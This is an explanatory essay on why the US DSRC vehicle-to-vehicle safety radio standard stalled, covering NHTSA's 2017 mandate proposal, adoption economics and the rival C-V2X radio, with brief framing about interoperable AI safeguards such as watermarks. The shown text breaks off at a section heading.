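# Why government-backed interoperable safety standards stall, and what that means for AI safeguards

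## What DSRC was and how it ended

Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC) is a radio technology, closely related to Wi-Fi, that lets vehicles send safety messages directly to each other and to roadside equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages civilian radio spectrum in the United States, set aside a band for it in 1999, hoping cars would use it to warn drivers of crashes, but hardly any ever did. The FCC has since chosen a successor technology, and the last American DSRC roadside transmitters must shut down on 14 December 2026.

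DSRC is an interoperable safety standard, meaning a shared technical specification that protects people only if different firms' products can work with each other through it. Unlike a seat belt, which protects its wearer whatever equipment other cars have, a DSRC radio is useless unless another one is nearby. Some AI safeguards depend on other firms in the same way. If one company's image generator hides a mark in its pictures to show that AI made them, the mark helps only where other companies' software looks for it. The reasons DSRC failed are disputed, but they bear on whether such safeguards are likely to succeed.

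### One crash, step by step

Two cars approach a junction on crossing roads, each at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), and will reach the middle at the same moment. A building on the corner blocks each driver's view of the other car. Radar and cameras also need a clear line of sight, so they can't detect it either.

With DSRC, each car broadcasts a short packet of data called the Basic Safety Message. If software in another car receives the message and calculates that the two cars' paths will meet, it warns the driver in time to brake. Engineers call direct messages between vehicles V2V. The term V2X also includes messages between vehicles and anything else, such as traffic lights and pedestrians.

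The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety rules for American cars, and in 2017 it proposed to require V2V radios in new ones. The text of the proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), reports that about 771,000 collisions between light vehicles each year involved one car crossing or turning into another's path, the kind of crash that on-board sensors handle worst. These collisions killed 1,871 people a year. Rear-end collisions were nearly twice as common, at about 1.49 million, but killed 562.

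V2V relied on messages between vehicles, so it could not help a car that slid off the road into a tree. Of the roughly 33,000 road deaths a year in NHTSA's figures, 7,325 came from crashes between light vehicles, the only kind the proposal covered. A flawless system in every car could have prevented at most about 22 per cent of deaths.

The Basic Safety Message carries the car's position, speed, heading and brake status. It can also include details that no outside sensor could detect, such as whether the stability control has activated. The position comes from a GPS receiver, and most of the other data comes from the car's internal network. A cheap add-on unit with no link to that network can still broadcast the car's position, which is enough for other cars to warn their drivers about it. But the unit can't tell whether the turn signal is on, so it may be unable to offer Left Turn Assist,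 which warns drivers against turning across oncoming traffic.

Cars send the message ten times a second. In Communications of the ACM's *Car Talk*, Debby Bezzina of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute said the transmitting cars in a trial there repeated "Here I am!" at that rate. NHTSA put the message's range at 300 metres or more in every direction, nearly double that of some on-board sensors.

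At the junction above, the two cars come within 300 metres of each other when each is about 212 metres from the crossing, a little over ten seconds before impact. Stopping from that speed takes perhaps 60 metres, including reaction time, so the driver needs a warning at least three seconds before impact. By then the receiving car has dozens of readings, because each car broadcasts every two metres it travels.

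The real margin is smaller than this because walls weaken radio signals at these frequencies. In *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), the order that ended DSRC, the FCC relied on walls to help keep indoor Wi-Fi from interfering with vehicle radios on neighbouring frequencies. If the building on the corner halved the range, the first message would arrive about five seconds before impact, which is still enough time. GPS also works less well among tall buildings, and NHTSA acknowledged that on-board sensors keep working there.

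### The layers, and why they all have to match

The bottom layer of DSRC is the radio standard, IEEE 802.11p, a variant of Wi-Fi that specifies how a unit turns bits into radio waves and how nearby units share the airwaves. A laptop has to join a Wi-Fi network before it can exchange data, but 802.11p drops that step because two cars approaching a junction don't have time for it. A companion family of standards, IEEE 1609, covers channel switching, routing, and security. The FCC's rules gave first priority to messages about safety of life, then to public safety messages, then to everything else.

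The message format, SAE J2735, is a layer above the radio and comes from the engineering society that writes many of the car industry's standards. It lists the items in a Basic Safety Message and fixes how a unit encodes them, so that a receiver doesn't mistake a speed for a compass heading. NHTSA wanted the message content to be the same whichever radio a car used.

Then there is the matter of trust. A system that sounds alarms on the strength of broadcasts from strangers is an obvious target, since a prankster with a transmitter could fill a motorway with phantom cars. NHTSA proposed a public key infrastructure, the same kind of arrangement that lets a web browser check that a bank's site is genuine. It works like this:

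1. An authority, the Security Credential Management System, issues digital certificates to each approved radio.
2. The radio holds a secret key that matches its certificate, and uses the key to sign every message it sends.
3. The receiving car checks the signature against the certificate, and checks that the certificate really came from the authority.
4. If both checks pass, the car can treat the message as the unaltered output of an approved unit, though it has never encountered that unit before.

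A valid signature shows where a message came from, but not whether it is true. An approved car with a broken speed sensor would send wrong speeds with valid signatures. NHTSA therefore also proposed that units report misbehaviour to the authority and receive information from it about misbehaviour elsewhere, so that they could block messages from faulty or hostile senders. Radios would need tamper-resistant hardware to stop thieves extracting the keys. To protect privacy, a message could not contain the owner's name, the vehicle identification number or anything else that someone could reasonably link to a person.

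Message authentication was the least settled part of the design. As late as 2017, NHTSA was inviting comment on two looser versions. One let carmakers use any method that allowed a receiver to confirm the source of a message, and the other had no authentication requirement. The certificate system also needed an organisation to run it for as long as the cars stayed on the road, and a carmaker cannot build that into a car at the factory.

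Each layer can fail on its own. If one carmaker picks a different radio, other cars receive its broadcasts as noise. DSRC has this problem with cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), a later vehicle radio that comes from mobile phone standards. C-V2X can carry the same sort of safety message in the same band, but a DSRC unit cannot decode it. If the carmaker keeps the common radio but changes the message format, other cars receive the bits intact but cannot interpret them. If it keeps both but takes its certificates from an authority that the other firms don't recognise, their cars can read its messages but will discard them. Rival carmakers had to agree on all of these layers before any of them could sell a useful warning.

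Carmakers could make their vehicles communicate when somebody else organised the work. Communications of the ACM reported that DaimlerChrysler got a Mercedes-Benz and a Dodge to exchange messages in public in 2006. Bezzina later managed a $31 million government-funded trial that put nearly 3,000 V2V vehicles on the streets of Ann Arbor, Michigan. Most of them could only transmit. About 400 could also receive messages and sound a tone. Another 64, from makers including Ford, General Motors, Honda, Toyota and Volkswagen, were fully equipped, with warnings that drivers could see, hear and feel.

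The Ann Arbor trial is good evidence that different firms' cars could work together in ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence that DSRC saves lives. The vehicles covered 27 million miles. At the national rate of roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, that distance would produce about fifty crashes, only a handful of them at crossings. Those numbers are too small to measure a reduction, so the official estimates of crashes avoided come from modelling. The trial also avoided the problem that later ended DSRC, because public money had put thousands of radios into one small city at once.

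### From reservation to shutdown

Walker (2022), in *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. Federal Communications Commission*, a federal appeals court ruling, traced the story back to an act of Congress. The main dates are these:

- **1998:** Congress passes the Transportation Equity Act for the 21st Century. It directs the Department of Transportation to develop a national "intelligent transportation system" and the FCC to consider the spectrum that such a system would need.
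- **October 1999:** The FCC, in consultation with the department, reserves 75 megahertz, from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz. This is the 5.9 GHz band.
- **August 2014:** The department publishes a report on V2V's readiness, and NHTSA gives notice that it means to propose a requirement.
- **January 2017:** NHTSA proposes that all new light vehicles carry V2V radios, with DSRC as the technology.
- **December 2019:** The FCC proposes to hand most of the band to Wi-Fi and similar devices.
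- **November 2020:** The FCC adopts the plan. Vehicles keep 30 megahertz and must move from DSRC to C-V2X.
- **August 2022:** The appeals court upholds the FCC's decision.
- **November 2023:** NHTSA withdraws its 2017 proposal.
- **November 2024:** The FCC completes its C-V2X rules and gives DSRC two more years.
- **14 December 2026:** Permission to run DSRC roadside units ends.

Little DSRC equipment was ever deployed. Walker quoted the FCC's finding that in 2020 "no commercially-marketed vehicles" used the band for safety features. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) described DSRC deployment over two decades as "extremely sparse" and counted 124 active licensees nationwide. Their licences covered roadside equipment, since units inside vehicles need no individual licence. Eighty-two of the licensees had never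 confirmed that they had left the part of the band that went to Wi-Fi, and the FCC thought many of them probably had no registered transmitters there to begin with.

Places that deployed DSRC have had to replace it. Utah's transport department told the FCC that it could not turn off its in-vehicle units remotely and would replace them all with C-V2X units. California's transport department was still converting roadside units this year (Caltrans 2026).

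When NHTSA withdrew the rule, it still wrote in its Federal Register notice (2023) that V2V and related technologies "hold tremendous promise to improve safety". It said it was stopping because a new radio had arrived and the FCC had changed the rules for the band. It did not cite its main worry from 2017, that carmakers would not act unless required to.

### Five terms

The argument over what went wrong draws on some vocabulary from economics and regulation.

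A *network externality* is the effect by which one user's adoption makes a product more valuable to other users. Each new telephone subscriber, for example, gives existing subscribers another person to call. The effect is unusually severe in V2V because a warning works only if both cars have radios. If a share *p* of cars have radios and traffic mixes at random, the chance that both cars at a junction have one is *p* × *p*. That chance is 1 per cent when one car in ten has a radio, 25 per cent when half do, and 81 per cent when nine in ten do.

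*Critical mass* is the share of adopters above which the next user benefits enough to adopt without outside pressure. For example, a shop will start to accept a new payment card once enough of its customers carry one. Early buyers of V2V cars would have bought them when the share was far below critical mass, and it could only have risen slowly because cars last so long.

*Lock-in* means staying with a technology because switching is costly, even when a better one exists. For example, a country may keep an awkward railway gauge because changing it would mean relaying the track and altering the trains. The term usually describes technologies in wide use, but DSRC had barely spread. If the term applies here, people stayed with DSRC because of spectrum rules, published standards and years of research, not because millions of radios were in use.

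A *mandate* is a legal duty to adopt a standard, like the rule that new cars must have seat belts. The 1999 reservation gave carmakers radio spectrum to transmit on but did not require them to use it. NHTSA's proposal eighteen years later would have created a mandate.

A *technology-neutral rule* sets the required result and leaves the choice of technology open, such as a rule that a car must stop within a certain distance, whatever brakes it has. The 2017 proposal went a small way toward this by letting carmakers use some other radio. But according to the Federal Register notice, that radio would have had to interoperate with DSRC, so a car with only C-V2X could not have complied. Neutrality is easy for brakes because one car's brakes don't have to work with another's, but when a standard's whole value comes from compatibility, somebody has to choose what everyone's equipment must be compatible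 with.

### Three explanations

One explanation for DSRC's failure is that no carmaker would install the radios first. The first to do so would have paid for equipment that had almost no signals to receive, so each firm waited for the others, and only a mandate could have ended the wait.

A rival explanation is that the government committed to a technology too early. On this view, the FCC tied the band to one radio technology before anyone knew what cars would need. Mobile phone standards and on-board sensors then improved for twenty years while DSRC did not, and by the time NHTSA was ready to require it, carmakers had better alternatives.

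Others blame government for changing its mind. Regulatory drift is delay, reversal or disagreement among public bodies that leaves firms unsure which rule will hold. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, so they had little reason to build around a band that one agency wanted to fill with safety radios and another wanted to give to Wi-Fi.

All of these explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different advice. If DSRC stalled because nobody would go first, a mandate in 2010 would have solved the problem. If the radio was the wrong choice, the same mandate would have put the wrong radio into tens of millions of cars. If drift was to blame, the choice of radio and the date of the mandate mattered less than whether the agencies would stick to them.

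## The case that no carmaker would go first without a mandate

A carmaker that fitted DSRC radios before its rivals would have charged its customers for equipment that had no signals to receive. NHTSA based its case for a mandate on that problem. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014), the notice that opened the rulemaking, it argued that no single manufacturer has a reason to build cars that talk to other cars "if there are no other vehicles to talk to". NHTSA predicted a "likely market failure", meaning that firms and buyers who each acted sensibly would leave everyone worse off than they needed to be.

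By 2017 the argument was more detailed. A radio costs the same however many other cars have one, but its benefit depends on how many do. Some of that benefit goes to people in other cars, which the buyer has little reason to pay for. And because cars stay on the road so long, carmakers would have to keep fitting radios through years of poor returns, whatever the economy did. NHTSA called this a classic "collective action" problem.

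The Intelligent Transportation Society of America (ITS America), an industry body that later sued the FCC over the band, agreed. Its president called the problem a "Chicken and Egg" conundrum in *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication* (Hopper, 2017). MEMA (2017), the trade body for parts suppliers, backed the mandate too, though its members stood to sell the radios.

Carmakers were less united, but many told NHTSA that the government should take a large role, including by requiring the devices and protecting the band from other users. According to NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), the cost-benefit study behind the proposal, Honda supported a mandate and Fiat Chrysler preferred to leave adoption to the market. Firms don't often ask a regulator to make them install something, so these requests are decent evidence that they saw the waiting problem. But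 a mandate would also have helped them keep spectrum that cable and Wi-Fi companies wanted.

### The adoption arithmetic

When a share *p* of cars have radios, both cars have one in *p*² of encounters. Hopper used the same rule to measure how useful V2V would be at each stage of adoption. But someone who buys a radio has a higher chance, *p*, that it will work in a given encounter, because only the other car might lack one.

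Suppose a radio costs $300 and would be worth $1,000 to its owner over the years of ownership if every car had one. If only a share *p* of cars have one, it is worth $1,000 × *p*, so buying it pays only when *p* is above 30 per cent.

| Share of cars with a radio | Encounters in which both cars have one | Value of a $300 radio to its buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $100 |
| 30% | 9% | $300 |
| 50% | 25% | $500 |
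| 70% | 49% | $700 |
| 100% | 100% | $1,000 |

In this example, nobody will pay for a radio until 30 per cent of cars have one, so without a mandate the share never reaches 30 per cent. If a mandate puts radios in all new cars, and new cars replace 6 per cent of the fleet each year, the share reaches 30 per cent after five years. From then on, the radio is worth its price to the next buyer even without the mandate. Six per cent is realistic, since NHTSA expected sales of about 16 million in 2021, in a fleet of 242 million.

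The 30 per cent threshold counts only the buyer's benefit, but each new radio also gives every existing owner another car to hear from. With *N* cars on the road and a share *p* of them equipped, *N* × *p* owners each get $1,000 × *p*, for a total of $1,000 × *N* × *p*². One more owner raises that total by $2,000 × *p*, half of which goes to the new owner. Drivers as a group therefore gain from another purchase once $2,000 × *p* is more than the radio's $300 cost, which happens when *p* passes 15 per cent. Between 15 and 30 per cent, people turn down radios that would be worth more to drivers as a group than they cost, because half the benefit would go to other owners.

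Several of the model's omissions make adoption look harder to start than it would be. It treats all buyers as alike, though some would pay for a radio much earlier than others. Traffic in the model mixes at random, but commuters in one town keep meeting the same cars, so a local cluster could pass 30 per cent long before the country did. The model also leaves out other uses for the radio, such as receiving useful messages from traffic lights, which would give it some value even to the only owner in the country. Another omission makes the start look easier than it would be, because drivers who ignore the warnings get nothing from them, however many cars have radios.

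The biggest omission is that a buyer keeps a car for years, so the benefit depends on the average share of cars with radios over that time. NHTSA projected that under its mandate the share would rise from 3.3 per cent in the first year to 55.8 per cent in the tenth, averaging just under 30 per cent over the ten years. In the example, a first-year buyer who kept the car for all ten years would almost get the $300 back, if the car also had the software to give warnings. For a buyer who sold it after five years, the average share would have been only 15 per cent. Without a mandate, neither buyer would have had much reason to expect the share to rise at all.

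### Why adoption can stay at zero

If all buyers are alike, the share of cars with radios can settle only at zero or 100 per cent. Below 30 per cent, nobody buys a radio, the existing ones are scrapped with their cars, and the share falls to zero. Above 30 per cent, everybody buys one and the share rises to 100 per cent. Both outcomes are stable, even though every driver is $700 better off when all cars have radios.

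Economists worked out the general theory in the 1980s. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled buyers who decide whether to join a network based on how large they expect it to become. More than one set of expectations can prove correct. If everyone expects a network to be small, few people join and it stays small.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied what they called excess inertia, in which users stay with an old technology although they would gain by moving together to a new one. One result in their *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) complicates NHTSA's argument for a mandate. If firms decide one after another, and each knows that all the others would gain from the change, they all change. The first firm moves because it can foresee that the rest will follow. But when firms are unsure of each other's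 preferences, two may each be willing to follow but not keen enough to lead, so neither moves, though both would have preferred to. Letting them talk first removes that kind of stalemate.

Carmakers are large firms whose engineers sit on the same standards committees, so they probably weren't stuck merely because they didn't know each other's intentions. Farrell and Saloner's second paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), fits V2V better. In its model, users arrive over time, and the first to choose a new technology have few others to connect with. They may reject it even when their adopting it would greatly benefit later users. A carmaker could have been sure that its rivals would follow and still have had little to offer the customers who bought its cars in the first few years. The paper also describes the opposite mistake, in which users rush to a new technology that they would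 have done better to leave alone.

### What NHTSA proposed and expected to gain

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Advances Deployment Of Connected Vehicle Technology* (2016) announced the proposal on 13 December, a month before its formal publication. The proposal would require radios in half of new light vehicles in the first year of the phase-in, three-quarters in the second, and all in the third. NHTSA assumed it would issue the final rule in 2019 and that the phase-in would start in 2021. Owners would not get a switch to turn the radio off.

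The mandate covered the radios but not the warning software, for which NHTSA did not yet have test procedures. NHTSA expected carmakers to add the warnings anyway, since each would cost only about a dollar once a car had a radio. That is reasonable, because when other cars are already transmitting, a carmaker can add a warning that works for its customers at once, without waiting for other carmakers to add it too. Still, all of the estimated benefits depend on carmakers adding the warnings. NHTSA assumed that they would put Left Turn Assist and Intersection Movement Assist, which warns of cars approaching from the side, in none of their new radio-equipped cars in 2021, in 40 per cent in 2025, and in all of them by 2028.

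To estimate the crashes avoided, NHTSA refined the *p*² rule. In a crash between crossing cars, both need radios but only one needs the software, because one driver's braking may be enough. In a left-turn crash, the turning car must have the software. NHTSA projected that in 2030 about 56 per cent of cars would have radios and 34 per cent would also have the software. On those figures, the system could act in 26 per cent of crossing crashes and 19 per cent of left-turn crashes. NHTSA then multiplied these shares by how often a warning would prevent the crash, which it estimated by computer simulation at 43 to 56 per cent for crossing cars and 37 to 63 per cent for left turns.

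| Year | Cars with radios | Cars with radios and warnings | Lives saved that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.3% | 0% | 0 |
| 2025 | 27.4% | 5.2% | 23–31 |
| 2030 | 55.8% | 33.7% | 244–332 |
| 2040 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 789–1,087 |
| 2060 | 100% | 99.8% | 987–1,365 |

The equipment would cost $249 to $351 per car, depending on whether the car needed one radio or two. NHTSA also counted the cost of the certificate system, the communications network and the extra fuel cars would burn because of the added weight. Averaged over all new cars, including those without radios during the phase-in, the total was $135 to $301 per car, or $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion a year.

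In 2025, the country would spend at least $3.7 billion and save at most about thirty lives. NHTSA expected cumulative benefits to overtake cumulative costs between 2029 and 2032, valuing each death avoided at $9.7 million. It left out the value of the spectrum for other uses, which it promised to include in the final analysis.

NHTSA also considered a voluntary version, which it called an "if-equipped" standard. Carmakers could choose whether to install V2V, but any car that had it would have to follow the common specification. NHTSA assumed that the share of new cars with radios would rise to 25 per cent by 2025 and stay there, because carmakers would fit them mainly to models priced above $30,000, which made up about a quarter of the market. If a quarter of all cars eventually had radios, a sixteenth of encounters would be between two equipped cars. NHTSA therefore estimated that the voluntary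 version would provide at most 6 per cent of the mandate's maximum yearly benefits, at about 26 per cent of the mandate's cost. It also cited a finding by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group, that mandates could bring forward the spread of some crash-avoidance systems by up to 15 years.

However, the result depends on the 25 per cent ceiling, which was an assumption. NHTSA based it loosely on how other advanced equipment had spread without a mandate. It did not estimate what would happen without government action, because it believed V2V would not appear at all. The analysis shows what would follow if carmakers didn't equip most of their cars voluntarily, but it isn't evidence that they wouldn't.

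NHTSA's figures even give some reason to doubt that adoption would stall at 25 per cent. For cars built in 2050, when nearly every car would have a radio, the estimated lifetime benefits are roughly $1,700 to $2,800 per new car, against a cost of about $200 to $250. If buyers valued radios that highly, the tipping point in the earlier example would fall from 30 per cent to 15 per cent or less. Adoption should then keep rising once a quarter of the fleet had radios, so it would stall there only if buyers valued radios much less than NHTSA did. That may well be the case, because some of the savings go to insurers and to other people stuck in traffic, and few car buyers value their own safety the way a government economist does. But even with adoption stuck at a quarter of new cars, NHTSA calculated that the voluntary version would pay for itself some time between 2037 and 2055.

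### The Ann Arbor trial

NHTSA's confidence that the radios would work came largely from the Ann Arbor trial, formally the Safety Pilot Model Deployment. The trial ran from August 2012 to February 2014 and tested six warnings, including the two in the benefit estimates. The other four warned of a car stopped or slowing ahead, hard braking further up the road, vehicles in the blind spot, and unsafe overtaking.

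The aim was to find out whether the prototypes worked, but, in NHTSA's words, "not necessarily how well they worked". They worked in the sense that drivers got warnings in the situations the designers had in mind. Left Turn Assist had an obvious weakness, since it came on only when the driver used the turn signal, and many drivers don't signal in dedicated turn lanes.

Another finding bears more directly on the need for a regulator. The published standards left so much open to interpretation that devices following them could not reliably work together. The carmakers, suppliers and officials in the trial had to write extra protocols to close the gaps. If two carmakers had each bought radios built to the standard in 2012, their cars might not have been able to communicate with each other. Somebody had to settle the details for everyone, though not necessarily through a mandate.

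### Whether the market had failed

Gerald Brock, a telecommunications professor at George Washington University, and Lindsay Scherber, a graduate student there, objected to NHTSA's reasoning at the first opportunity. In *Public Interest Comment on The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Advance Notice* (2014), they argued that a product's value can depend on other people using it without the market for it failing. They cited the economists Stanley Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who had pointed out that if moving everyone to a better technology is worth more than it costs, somebody can make money by arranging the move.

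V2V is harder to start with a small group of keen users than the telephone or the fax machine was, because drivers can't choose which cars they will meet. Early telephones linked a few people or businesses who badly wanted to talk to each other. Fax machines spread in the 1980s without any government push, and two offices that had them could use them every day. The nearest V2V equivalent would be a city equipping its own buses and traffic lights, which would be useful but wouldn't help two strangers driving towards the same junction.

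Large firms can also coordinate on a standard themselves. Philips and Sony were developing incompatible compact disc players, but merged their designs into one standard and arranged with CBS Records and other music companies to have discs in the shops when the players arrived. Carmakers could in principle have struck a similar deal. In March 2016 they agreed with NHTSA to make automatic emergency braking standard equipment, though no law required it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also argued that firms can make their devices interoperable without a mandate.

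A common design would not have been enough, however. The first buyer of a compact disc player could use it that evening, but even if every carmaker had agreed to fit radios on the same day, their customers would have waited years for the older cars around them to wear out. Each firm would also have had to trust the others to keep paying through those years. If the others stopped, a carmaker with a sixth of the market would eventually cover one in thirty-six encounters, because both cars need a radio. Emergency braking was an easier promise to make because it protects the buyer whatever other firms do.

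Brock and Scherber's other example, Picturephone, is harder to answer. AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, launched this video-calling service in the early 1970s, but it attracted few subscribers. A Picturephone was useless for calling anyone who didn't have one. It was also expensive, and an ordinary telephone call was nearly as good, so Brock and Scherber thought demand would have been limited anyway. A law requiring every household to buy a Picturephone would have solved the adoption problem but wasted a great deal of money. If V2V was like that, carmakers were right not to fit it, and there was no failure for a mandate to correct.

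In 2017, NHTSA responded to some of these objections. It conceded that some network products, such as mobile phones, had spread quickly without government help. But it expected V2V to spread more slowly, because a significant part of the benefit from each purchase goes to other drivers with radios and because cars stay in use for a long time. It also asked the public for more examples on either side. NHTSA in effect answered the Picturephone objection with its estimates that V2V would be worth several times its price at full adoption. That answer depends on the assumption that nothing else would come along to prevent the same crashes.

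Brock and Scherber also thought that NHTSA was underrating what the industry was already doing. General Motors had announced in September 2014 that its 2017 Cadillac CTS would have V2V. But the announcement came less than three weeks after NHTSA published its plan for a mandate, so GM may have expected the law to make its rivals follow. The car would also have had very few others to exchange signals with. If Cadillac had sold, say, 100,000 of them, they would have made up about one in 2,400 American cars, and by the arithmetic of the earlier example, each radio would have been worth 41 cents to its owner. Rivals did not follow, and by 2020 the FCC could find no car on the market that used the band for safety. During the fight over the band that year, the industry offered to deploy five million devices, but even those would have equalled only about 2 per cent of the fleet.

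One of Brock and Scherber's objections to the mandate supports NHTSA's case. They pointed out that early buyers would pay about $350 for the radio and might well replace the car before enough others had radios to make the warnings useful. They thought this especially unfair to low-income buyers of cheap cars, because the radio would raise the price by a larger percentage. But the high price and delayed benefit are also why early buyers would never have chosen the radio for themselves. A mandate may be worth having, but it doesn't make the early radios more useful, and it makes early buyers pay for a network that mostly benefits later ones.

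Carmakers installed almost no V2V radios in the twenty-one years that spectrum was reserved for them. That fits NHTSA's explanation, but it also fits the view that drivers didn't want V2V enough. A comparison with other equipment in NHTSA's analysis helps a little to separate the two. Forward-collision and lane-departure warnings, which rely on a car's own sensors, cost about $300 each, about the same as a V2V radio. NHTSA projected from its new-car ratings data that carmakers would offer both warnings, as standard or optional equipment, on all new models by 2018. Yet the same firms, selling to the same customers, installed almost no V2V radios. The obvious difference is that a forward-collision warning works even if no other car has one. But a carmaker could also improve its cameras and radar whenever it liked, while a DSRC radio had to match a specification that no single firm could change.

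## The case that the technology was fixed too early and overtaken

Regulators had settled most of DSRC's specification by 2004. Brent Skorup's *The Department of Transportation’s Proposed Vehicle-to-Vehicle Technology Mandate Is Unprecedented and Hasty* (Mercatus Center, 2017) lists the details the FCC had written into its rules by then, including the transmission standard, the power limits and even the antenna height. DSRC's designers had chosen channels 10 megahertz wide so that manufacturers could reuse Wi-Fi chips from about 2000. In January 2004, officials told reporters they expected DSRC to be on sale the following year. The FCC let mobile phone companies choose their own radio standards, and the companies moved through several generations of them while DSRC stayed the same.

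In 2014 NHTSA asked the public how it could be sure that V2V was the most cost-effective technology available. Brock and Scherber replied that NHTSA couldn't be sure, and that more analysis or experts wouldn't help, because nobody can forecast which technology will win over several decades. They advised NHTSA to write rules that would be easy to change. By their argument, DSRC could have been the best radio available in 1999 and still have been a poor choice for cars that would go on sale in 2021 and stay on the road until 2040.

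To illustrate the problem, Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, imagined a 1995 law requiring a mobile phone in every car. Under that law, he wrote in the comments on his post *The DSRC/V2V/Connected Car Emperor has no clothes*, every car in 2017 would have had a phone with 1995 technology.

The critics disagreed about what should happen instead. In *The Reports of V2V's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, written for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Hagemann (2017) allowed that a V2V mandate might be appropriate if it didn't name DSRC. In *The Department of Transportation Should Maintain Strict Tech Neutrality for V2X Devices*, Skorup (2019) asked officials not to favour any radio technology, and accepted that DSRC might still win. Templeton thought, in *V2V and the challenge of cooperating technology*, that sensors had made direct radio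 of any kind hardly worth the effort.

### How the rival radio works

C-V2X comes from 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile phone standards. 3GPP finished the first version in September 2016, three months before NHTSA announced its proposal to require DSRC. Although the C stands for "cellular", cars don't need a phone mast to use Mode 4, the mode designed for crash warnings. They transmit directly to each other and divide up the channel among themselves. Gonzalez-Martín, Sepulcre and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analytical Models of the Performance of C-V2X Mode 4 Vehicular Communications* that Mode 4 works this way because safety warnings can't depend on whether a car has coverage.

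Two radios that transmit at once on the same channel can garble each other's messages. Like Wi-Fi, DSRC deals with this by listening before sending. If the channel is quiet, a radio transmits immediately. Otherwise it waits for quiet plus a short random delay, so that the waiting radios don't all start together. This is very quick when there are few cars nearby. In heavy traffic, more of the random delays coincide and messages collide. The sender can't detect this, because receivers don't acknowledge broadcasts. Two cars that are out of range of each other may also both find the channel quiet and transmit at the same moment to a third car between them.

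C-V2X radios reserve time slots, each a thousandth of a second long. According to *IEEE 802.11bd & 5G NR V2X* (2019), each radio monitors the channel for one second, works out which slots its neighbours are likely to use next, and reserves one that looks free. At ten messages a second, it keeps the reservation for 5 to 15 messages and announces it to nearby cars with each message.

Reservations fail when two cars pick the same slot. A radio can't receive while it is transmitting, so neither car detects the clash, and their messages keep colliding until one of them moves to another slot. If the clash lasts for fifteen messages, or 1.5 seconds, each car at the blind junction described earlier would travel 30 metres without hearing the other. DSRC's message collisions are more scattered, so a car that misses one message has a fair chance of receiving the next.

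DSRC and C-V2X turn bits into radio waves in different ways, so neither can decode the other. They are nearly the same above the radio layer, and *DSRC vs. C-V2X for Safety Applications*, by the vehicle radio chipmaker Autotalks, describes their network, security and application layers as identical. A car could carry both radios, but a software update can't turn one into the other.

DSRC and C-V2X don't share a channel well either, since a DSRC unit may treat a C-V2X transmission as background noise and transmit at the same time. *Performance Analysis of IEEE 802.11p Preamble Insertion in C-V2X Sidelink Signals* (2022) examined a partial fix in which each C-V2X transmission begins with the short pattern that opens a DSRC one. A DSRC unit would then detect that the channel was busy and wait, though it still couldn't decode the message.

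### Which radio performs better

The tests most favourable to C-V2X came from its backers. The 5G Automotive Association, an industry group that promotes C-V2X, found in its own trials that the technology "consistently, and in many cases overwhelmingly" outperformed DSRC, Traffic Technology Today reported. *Link level performance comparison between LTE V2X and DSRC* (Hu, Chen and Zhao, 2017) found that the cellular radio covered a larger area than DSRC. Chen was an executive at Datang, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had helped develop the cellular radio.

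Hu and colleagues got their result from a link-level simulation, which follows a message from one transmitter to one receiver. This is a reasonable way to measure range, but it leaves out the effect of many vehicles transmitting at once. *Multiple Access in Cellular V2X* (2018) cites a link-level comparison that C-V2X won in most highway and urban scenarios, but notes that such work had not analysed lost messages and the gaps between successful ones in a full network.

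DSRC performs better in crowded conditions than its critics suggested. *A survey on road safety and traffic efficiency vehicular applications* (2024) describes simulations in which DSRC's radio standard delivered more messages than C-V2X in medium and heavy traffic. It also had less delay, because a C-V2X unit has to wait for its reserved slot. The simulations used European safety messages, whose timing and length vary with the car's movement, and reserving slots works poorly for irregular messages. American cars would normally send ten messages a second at regular intervals, so DSRC's advantage would probably be smaller in the United States.

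The results of comparisons also depend a good deal on the settings used. *Survey of Spectrum Regulation for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2020) describes a comparison in which C-V2X outperformed DSRC when DSRC ran at a low data rate. The survey, published the same year the FCC chose C-V2X, still listed a fair comparison of the two as an open question.

The most worrying figures on DSRC, quoted by Skorup, come from a 2016 study that NHTSA paid the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to do. The consultancy calculated that even if the radios took turns perfectly, one channel could support at most 204 cars sending ten messages a second. Heavy traffic could put 400 to 600 cars within range. With 256 units in a square 100 metres on a side, more than 45 per cent of messages would fail, compared with the 10 per cent limit that NHTSA proposed.

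Radios can relieve crowding by transmitting less often or at lower power, but C-V2X needs such measures too. *Connected and Automated Vehicles Investment and Smart Infrastructure in Tennessee Part 3* (2023) reports that the Department of Transportation used congestion controls for both kinds of radio when it tested more than 250 C-V2X units together.

Booz Allen found another problem that a better radio wouldn't solve. If the data in each message was only as accurate as the Ann Arbor trial required, the system could reliably predict collisions about 35 per cent of the time. Even one second before an inevitable crash, simulated units recognised it only 80 per cent of the time, and drivers need about three seconds to respond. C-V2X would carry the same messages, with the same errors in position and speed. Better positioning would improve predictions with either radio, though Booz Allen warned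 that the necessary accuracy might be hard to achieve.

C-V2X probably has a longer range than DSRC, but it isn't clearly better on crowded roads, where a collision warning system has to work. Templeton calls C-V2X superior but describes its direct mode as "almost identical in use to DSRC". Both DSRC and C-V2X's direct mode work only if other vehicles also use them, although Hagemann raised this as an objection that set DSRC apart from other V2V standards. The gap between the two radios seems much smaller than the gap between a 1995 phone and a modern one.

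### Why a different radio could hardly comply

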